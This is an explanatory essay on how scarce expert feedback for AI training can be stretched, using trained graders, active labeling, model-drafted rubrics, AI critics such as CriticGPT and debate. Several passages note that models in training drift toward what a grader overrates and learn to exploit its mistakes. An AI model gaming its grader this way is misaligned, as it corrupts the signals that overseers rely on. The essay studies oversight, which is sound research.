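No vendor publishes what share of its orders it fills on time and to standard. Nathan Lambert reports that vendors were booked weeks ahead, which could mean there were too few writers, and that much of the early work they delivered was unusable, which could mean there was too little supervision. Rejection rates are also ambiguous. The LexRubric team dropped about a quarter of its legal questions even though three experts had worked on each one. Some work is therefore rejected because good tests are hard to write, and neither more lawyers nor stricter managers would eliminate those rejections.

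A shortage of experts for general professional work seems unlikely, given the falling pay and abrupt dismissals. The interviewees' explanation, weak supervision, fits that evidence much better. There is almost no public evidence on pay in small specialties and less common jurisdictions, so the case for a shortage there rests on headcounts, which suggest that a developer could run out of suitable people quite quickly. An overall figure for experts' pay or hours could hide a shortage of one kind of expert behind a surplus of another.

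### Whether feedback takes time from patients and clients

Even if all of Mercor's 5,000 full-time equivalents were physicians, they would equal 3.5% of the physician shortage projected for 2038. Physicians' actual share of that work must be far smaller. The 2,500 cases in the Chinese medical project took 10 to 20 hours each to write and review, so the whole dataset took 12 to 25 working years. The 700,000 answers that OpenAI's physicians have reviewed would take about 29 working years at an assumed five minutes each, spread across many more doctors.

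Not all of those hours come out of clinic time. Moneywise describes doctors and lawyers as moonlighting, and 151,761 active American physicians work in administration, research and other jobs without direct patient care. For doctors who do see patients, evening work for an AI company may still affect their clinical work later. It could add to their fatigue, and 49% of physicians already reported burnout in a 2024 survey that the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis cites. Or it could pay well enough for them to give up a day of clinic. Nobody appears to have measured which happens more often.

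The effect could be noticeable in essential fields with few practitioners. About 137 million Americans live in areas officially short of mental health professionals. If 30 medical geneticists each gave up ten hours of clinic a week, the country would lose the equivalent of seven or eight full-time doctors, about 1% of the medical geneticists who see patients. Civil rights attorneys are a concern because many of their potential clients could never match $400 an hour.

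In security, experts can sometimes help fix software and train AI with the same work. A specialist who reproduces a flaw gives the maintainer a reason to fix it and the AI developer a reliable label for training. Writing artificial tasks doesn't reduce the backlog of real flaws, so an AI developer that is short of security experts could reasonably pay them to confirm real flaws first.

AI may affect the future supply of experts more than feedback work does. In *The training crisis* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026), Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that AI takes over the work that has traditionally trained junior lawyers. Legal employment as a whole is still growing, but Mehta reports that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired fewer 2025 graduates, though one year's figures can't establish the cause. If Roberts and Wilkins are right, today's experts learned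 to judge difficult merger memos by drafting simpler ones, and fewer people with that experience will be available to give feedback in ten or fifteen years.

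## How far a small number of expert judgements can go

A developer that can find only 150 suitable employment lawyers doesn't need them to read every memo its model writes. Researchers have tried four ways to get more from each expert: training a grader on a few expert scores, sending experts only the hard cases, letting models draft rubrics, and giving experts an AI critic.

### Training a grader on a few expert scores

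Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gathered 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to written answers, mostly in published studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The researchers call this collection GRAND-ROUNDS, and they used it to build a grader called PrecepTron:

1. They took a clinical task with a rubric, such as listing possible diagnoses for a patient.
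2. They set aside a fifth of the cases for training, or just two cases if the task had fewer than ten. This left between 2 and 46 training cases per task.
3. They repeated answers with rare scores, up to five times each, so that low, middling and high scores were closer to equally common.
4. They trained a small add-on to Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, to predict the physicians' scores.
5. They compared its scores with the physicians' scores on the remaining cases.

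The third step matters because most answers in these studies were good, so a grader could look accurate by giving nearly everything a high score. When the researchers skipped this step on one task, agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.72 to 0.51, even though the percentage of matching scores hardly changed.

In the table, two scores match if they differ by at most one point on a five-point scale or, for the other rubrics, by at most 10% of the maximum score. The approximate figures for PrecepTron are derived from the published comparisons.

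| Task | Physicians with each other | Best untuned frontier model | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published puzzle cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Writing consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 77% or more |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 88% or more |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61% |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 87% or less |

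PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. The untuned models often disagreed with the physicians and with one another, even though they had the same rubrics. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini matched the physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Claude was the harshest of the three on the puzzle cases and the most lenient on the emergency patients, so a developer can't use the same correction for a model's severity on every kind of case. Newer models may follow rubrics more closely.

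The table suggests that expert scores can be useful even without training a model. A developer who used them only to pick the best untuned model for each task would also have matched the physicians on three of the five tasks. This comparison slightly favours the untuned models, because it picks the best ones in hindsight. A hospital might still prefer PrecepTron, which it can run on its own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere.

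The two training cases also took more work than their number implies, since they came with 93 scored answers for the 19-point rubric. The researchers tried using fewer by putting five scored examples in the untuned model's instructions, but this lowered its agreement with physicians on consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

A grader trained this way copies the physicians' standard, including its faults. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of new puzzle cases, about 40 words out of a typical 1,080. PrecepTron still marked GPT-5 correct in 42% of cases when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in its list of ten, but in 12% when it had to come first. The researchers suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. If so, training a model against this grader would teach it to guess from the first sentence.

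Copying a standard can also be useful. A developer could build a separate grader for each of the three psychiatrists who disagreed about how a chatbot should state its limits, then compare their standards instead of averaging them. Buckley and colleagues similarly suggest replacing generalists' scores with specialists', or a national panel's with local physicians'. A grader also remains available when the experts no longer are. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of how well models handle European executives' decisions, relied on human experts and warns that newer models become harder to add as the experts who did the original grading become unavailable.

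Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, point out that the usual tests of trained graders neglect questions such as how long a grader stays accurate. This is especially important in training, where the model's answers change from one week to the next and drift towards whatever the grader overrates. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to evaluate finished models, so they didn't test it under these conditions.

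### Sending experts only the hard cases

If a model can already tell which of two memos is better most of the time, paying a lawyer to confirm the easy choices is wasteful. The problem is finding the hard ones without asking the lawyer. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for choices that don't fit the pattern of the others:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those picks.
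3. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. A large positive gap means that the pick fits the pattern the reward model has learned. A gap near or below zero means that it doesn't.
4. They reverse the picks that fit worst, which are very likely wrong, and ask people about the next worst.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the machine labels that fit best. Then they return to the third step.

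On everyday chatbot conversations, GPT-4o alone agreed with the human preferences 74.7% of the time. With human labels on 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelling 7% of the pairs raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced about a sixteenth as much improvement per label on the conversations and a fifth as much on the summaries. With no human labels, five rounds of the procedure raised accuracy on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%, in a version that started from a weaker model's picks.

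However, some of the "human" labels had been changed before the experiment. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human choices and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and models trained on the reversed labels did better. But it also removed many choices that are hard for a reward model to predict, so the resulting labels were easier to recover from a small sample. In medical data, the same step could reverse a clinician's unusual but correct choice.

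The saving in experts' hours would also be smaller than the saving in labels. If a hard case took each expert four times as long as an average one and needed three experts to settle it, the hardest 6% of cases would take 72% of the hours that one expert would need to label every case. This is a realistic worry in medicine, because psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects.

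A more serious problem is that the procedure looks for inconsistent choices, so it can miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred the better-written memo, even when that memo relied on an overturned case, the reward model would learn that preference and those pairs would look easy. A person checks some of the easy pairs, but fewer than one in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of catching a systematic error that affects 1% of the easy pairs, an expert would have to check about 300 of them at random. A developer in law or medicine could afford this check and would be unwise to skip it.

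Experts also differ in what they know and what they charge. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) tried to choose both the question and the person to answer it. They took their questions from biomedical papers published after their model's training data ended. They assumed that a paper's author could answer questions about it, and their system estimates from people's publications who else could. It then picks the combinations of question and expert that should improve the model most per dollar, and avoids questions that would teach the model the same thing.

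The researchers tried this with one doctor and four PhD students. A language model then judged whether the trained model's answers captured the main point of a reference answer. 15.2% of them did, compared with 12.5% for the best rival method and 7.5% when the researchers chose questions and experts at random. This is an improvement, but the trained model, Llama 2 from 2023, still missed the main point in about 85% of its answers.

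The $100 figure understates the cost of the experts' time, because the study priced answers at $0.10 to $0.50 to reflect differences in salary, and the experts did the work during their normal paid hours. At $150 an hour, $100 buys 40 minutes. Still, it makes sense to send each question to the least expensive expert who can answer it. For example, a legal secretary can check whether a filing deadline is right, and an employment lawyer can decide whether a dismissal was lawful.

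### Letting models draft the rubric

Writing rubrics takes more of an expert's time than scoring answers, so having a model draft them could save experts a lot of time. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics from different sources by training the same small model on each, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the grader had during training | Expert input for each question | HealthBench score |
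|---|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | None | 23.9% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the question alone | None | 32.0% |
| A reference answer but no rubric | Reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that people wrote | Whole rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | Reference answer | 35.9% |

Two-thirds of the improvement from the worst method to the best came from a rubric that needed no expert. The rest came from reference answers, which stand in for an expert's guidance. The human-written rubrics did no better than the model's, even though they should have had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the rubrics in the test.

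An expert could therefore write an answer and have a model turn it into criteria. But experts leave things out of their answers, as the physicians in ClinConsensus did, so the rubric would probably miss important points unless the model added them. An expert would still need to read the draft rubric.

Mercor's Brendan Foody has a more basic objection. In the Sequoia Capital talk, he compares a model that lists its own mistakes to a person grading their own homework. He argues that if the model could identify what was wrong with its legal memo, it could have written a better one. He makes exceptions for some code, for mathematics, and for training a weak model on criteria from a strong one. He guesses that half the criteria a model wrote for itself would be wrong. If he is even roughly right, RL would train the model to meet many wrong criteria.

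The strongest results in the table fall under one of his exceptions, because a stronger model wrote the rubrics for a weaker one. But Gunjal and colleagues also had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and the smallest was about the same size as the model in training. Training with its rubrics gave a score of 31.9%, compared with 23.9% without a rubric, and was within 2.3 points of the best of the six. So a model can write useful criteria for a model like itself, at least for ordinary medical questions and with a different model doing the grading. However, the 8-point gain could come from criteria that help a weak model use partial knowledge more reliably, such as when to mention warning symptoms. The result therefore doesn't show that the best available model can write criteria covering knowledge it lacks.

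Another result supports Foody. Removing the model-written criteria that described mistakes to avoid left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that such criteria are hard to write because predicting the model's mistakes often takes human expertise. For example, a doctor who has watched patients misread dosing instructions knows which mistakes to look for.

Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, started from the experts instead. Their model rewords a question before a search engine looks for documents. Experts graded about 100 of its attempts from 0 to 2 and explained why one worked better than another. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a language model could apply:

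- keeping the meaning of the question (0.35)
- keeping important names and dates (0.25)
- adding specific terms (0.25)
- producing one clean line of text (0.15)

Before training, the rubric's scores were compared with held-out expert grades. This check could have exposed the weak rubrics in JudgmentBench.

| Method | Searches with an answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| Search with the original question | 71.9% |
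| Train with pass-or-fail scores | 68.0% |
| Train with graded search scores | 71.9% |
| Train with graded search scores and the rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The model did better than leaving the question alone only when it was trained with the rubric, and then only slightly. It made almost no difference whether the rubric supplied 15% or 45% of the reward. The experts' 100 judgements were enough to train on 79,000 questions.

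It is less clear that the judgements had to come from experts. Bansal and colleagues didn't compare their rubric with one written by a model or a layperson, and someone without a background in finance could have written a criterion like "keep the names and dates". They also ran the experiment on general-knowledge questions with known answers, not on financial documents. They expect the method to work in law and medicine but haven't tried it there.

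Experts can also revise the instructions that a model follows when it writes training data. In *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians revised the prompts used to generate about 340,000 artificial medical questions. They narrowed an instruction to avoid outdated treatments, because an older treatment may be the right one in a poorly equipped hospital. They also removed phrases that implied the patient was in the United States. A few hours of discussion may have improved tens of thousands of questions, although the researchers didn't measure how much the changes helped.

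A clinician audited 60 items from an early version of the data and rejected 10. Because the sample was so small, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 28%. Two AI judges missed three of the six factual errors the clinician found and three of the four passages of invented content. The researchers changed their process to prevent the errors the clinician had found, but they could not have relied on the AI judges to find them.

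### Giving the expert an AI critic

A critic is a model that reads an answer and points out possible errors for a person to check. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to review code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

Training a critic requires someone who knows which criticisms are right. The researchers therefore paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was much easier than judging critiques of unfamiliar code because they already knew what a good critique should find. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic with RL. Without the hidden bugs, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were considerably worse.

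CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than human contractors did when reviewing the code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reviews being short, and secondly to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time.

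The critic also reported many bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its review wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the critic did. But they didn't find more real problems than the critic. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their contribution shifted from finding errors to rejecting false alarms.

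In another test, the critic reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second contractors rated only 6% of answers first rated flawless that poorly. The comparison exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some contractors may also have been persuaded by critiques of problems that didn't exist. Still, many of the errors found this way would otherwise have remained in the training data.

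The study is over two years old, and the programs were short. The researchers didn't train a model on the improved labels, so they couldn't show that a critic leads to better models, and they acknowledge that it might not. If a critic always misses the same kind of flaw and reviewers come to rely on it, none of the labels will record that flaw.

A possible remedy is to have a second model argue the other side, an approach called debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. If one model defends the memo on the tenant's lease and another attacks it, the attacker can name the ruling that overturned the case, which even a layperson can look up. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so a judge who couldn't have found the error can still recognise it when the attacker points it out.

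McAleese and colleagues describe encouraging early tests in which people judged debates about short science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But a client's file, unlike a story, often lacks the evidence needed to settle the question being debated.

Newer results are mixed. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading GPT-4's arguments for both answers gave people no overall advantage, but this wasn't a full debate because neither side had to answer the other. In software security, models that attack and defend code can train each other without a human judge, because running an exploit shows which one won. Debate should be most useful when the disagreement depends on something the judge can check. If two models disagree about whether advice is too cautious for a particular client, the judge needs to be a lawyer,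 though judging might take five minutes instead of fifty.

### How many expert labels a grader can save

Developers also need experts to find out how good a model is. If about half of a model's memos are sound, lawyers would have to check 1,067 memos chosen at random to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points. An automated grader could score a million memos, but if it is too lenient, scoring more memos won't correct its overestimate.

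The solution is to use both. Lawyers check a random sample, the grader scores the sample and everything else, and the developer adjusts the lawyers' average:

estimate = lawyers' average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on all memos − grader's average on the sample)

If the sample happens to contain unusually good memos, the grader's average will be higher on the sample than overall, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. A consistently lenient grader does not bias the estimate, because its leniency raises both averages equally.

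The number λ sets how much weight to give the adjustment. Let σ_e and σ_g be the standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the expert's and the grader's scores, and let r be the correlation between them. If machine scores are plentiful, the grader's overall average is almost exact, and the uncertainty comes from the n memos in the sample:

variance = (σ_e² − 2λrσ_eσ_g + λ²σ_g²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσ_e / σ_g, which gives:

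variance = σ_e²(1 − r²) / n

Without a grader, the variance would be σ_e² / n, so with the grader, the same precision requires only 1 − r² times as many expert labels.

| Correlation between grader and expert | Expert labels still needed | Memos for lawyers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,067 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 800 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 544 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 203 |

A grader that correlates with experts at 0.5 saves only a quarter of their work. A grader can also match most of the experts' verdicts without correlating with them. If 90% of memos are sound, a grader that approves everything will match the lawyers 90% of the time but save them no work, because its verdict never varies.

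For PrecepTron, agreement with experts corrected for chance is more informative than the percentage of matching scores. On the 19-point rubric, this measure rose from 0.62 to 0.80 with training. The correlation between PrecepTron's scores and the experts' is at least as high, so researchers using PrecepTron would need at most 36% of the usual expert scores, compared with at most 62% before training. On the emergency patients, the measure fell from 0.68 to 0.60 although the percentage of matching scores rose, so training may have made the grader less useful for reducing the need for expert scores on that task.

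The developer also has to know r, and finding it takes expert labels. These are expensive in fields such as medicine, so *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, examines how few would be enough.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate at a task than the model it tests, as can happen with the newest models, no method of correcting the grader's scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Their proof assumes yes-or-no scores and an estimate that is right on average.

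A grader's own errors limit how many expert labels it can replace. Suppose a model and a grader each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 900 right, and their mistakes are independent. The grader marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ, which happens on 180 questions. The model is actually right on half of these. The grader also misses the 10 questions that both got wrong. The correlation between its marks and the truth is about 0.62, so the developer still needs 61% of the expert labels it would need without the grader. If the grader were right 99% of the time, the developer would need only about 10%.

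In experiments with real models, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and then only when one of the best models available graded much weaker ones. They also found that uncorrected scores can be badly misleading. When Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, graded ten leading models of the day, it ranked them very inaccurately. A grader can mark a better model down for correct answers that the grader itself gets wrong.

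### Why training is different

Dorner and colleagues proved the limit of one-half for measuring a model's average score, so it doesn't mean that training needs at least half as many expert labels. RL depends instead on which of several attempts at the same task is better. If the grader scores every attempt at a task too high by the same amount, GRPO removes that error when it subtracts the group's average.

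The grader can also have information that the model lacks. The theorem applies to a grader no more accurate than the model, but a grader with a lawyer's rubric or a reference answer may judge memos much better than it could write them. The lawyer writes the rubric once, in a few hours, and the grader uses it on thousands of attempts. A count of expert labels leaves out this work, because the lawyer hasn't labelled any of the attempts. The roughly 100 judgements that Bansal and colleagues collected therefore don't contradict the theorem. However, measuring how good the trained model is in a field without known answers would still require new expert labels.

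Training can succeed even with a grader that makes many mistakes, as the reward model for secure code showed, provided most of the mistakes are random.

In other respects, training is harder than evaluation. A developer who knows that a grader is 5 points too generous on average can correct the average, but still doesn't know which memos deserved lower scores. And as the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, a correlation of 0.9 between the grader's scores and the experts' at the start of training may be much lower by the end. The formula can't be used to calculate how many expert judgements training requires, but a developer can use it to plan regular checks on whether the grader still agrees with experts.

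### Whether AI feedback removes the bottleneck

The case that AI will soon provide most expert feedback is strong. Repeated scoring used to take most of the people and time, but now it needs few people and little time. In the HealthBench experiment, two-thirds of the benefit of rubrics was achieved without an expert, and models already outscore doctors on some medical tests. McAleese and colleagues point out that models will keep improving at criticism while human intelligence stays the same. The weaknesses of AI critics in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the weaknesses they will have in 2027.

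Expert input still improved the results where researchers tested for it. The search for hard cases made almost no progress without human labels. The model-written rubrics lost about 4 points without reference answers, and PrecepTron's agreement with the physicians was 4 to 15 points lower without their scores. Better models may close these gaps, because much of what the experts supplied was knowledge that a model could in principle learn elsewhere.

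An AI judge may disagree with experts because the experts disagree among themselves, rather than because it lacks knowledge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared an AI judge with clinicians on pairs of medical answers. After correction for chance, agreement between the judge and the clinicians was 0.58 on overall preference but only 0.31 on which answer was safer. The clinicians' agreement with each other on safety was also 0.31. A better model can't resolve that disagreement, because there is no settled standard for it to learn. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and hospitals and patients will probably want that person to be a clinician.

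AI feedback therefore seems more likely to change experts' work than to end it. Experts will score fewer ordinary answers and spend more time setting standards, checking graders and settling disputes. Fewer people can do this work. For example, a newly qualified lawyer can mark a memo against a rubric but may not be able to tell that the rubric is wrong. Developers could therefore have more trouble finding the experts they need, even as they need fewer hours of expert work.

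How much expert time can be saved depends on how many tasks one standard can cover. Suppose a developer wants graders for 1,000 kinds of professional task, and each needs 100 expert judgements of ten minutes. That comes to about 17,000 hours, less than 1% of what Mercor's experts worked in a single quarter. Rewording search queries fits this pattern because the same four criteria apply to every query. The Ansys memo does not, because its rubric has to specify what happens to these employees' shares under this merger agreement, and the next memo will need a different answer. For work like that, a model can draft the rubric and a critic can look for gaps, but a lawyer still has to read the agreement.
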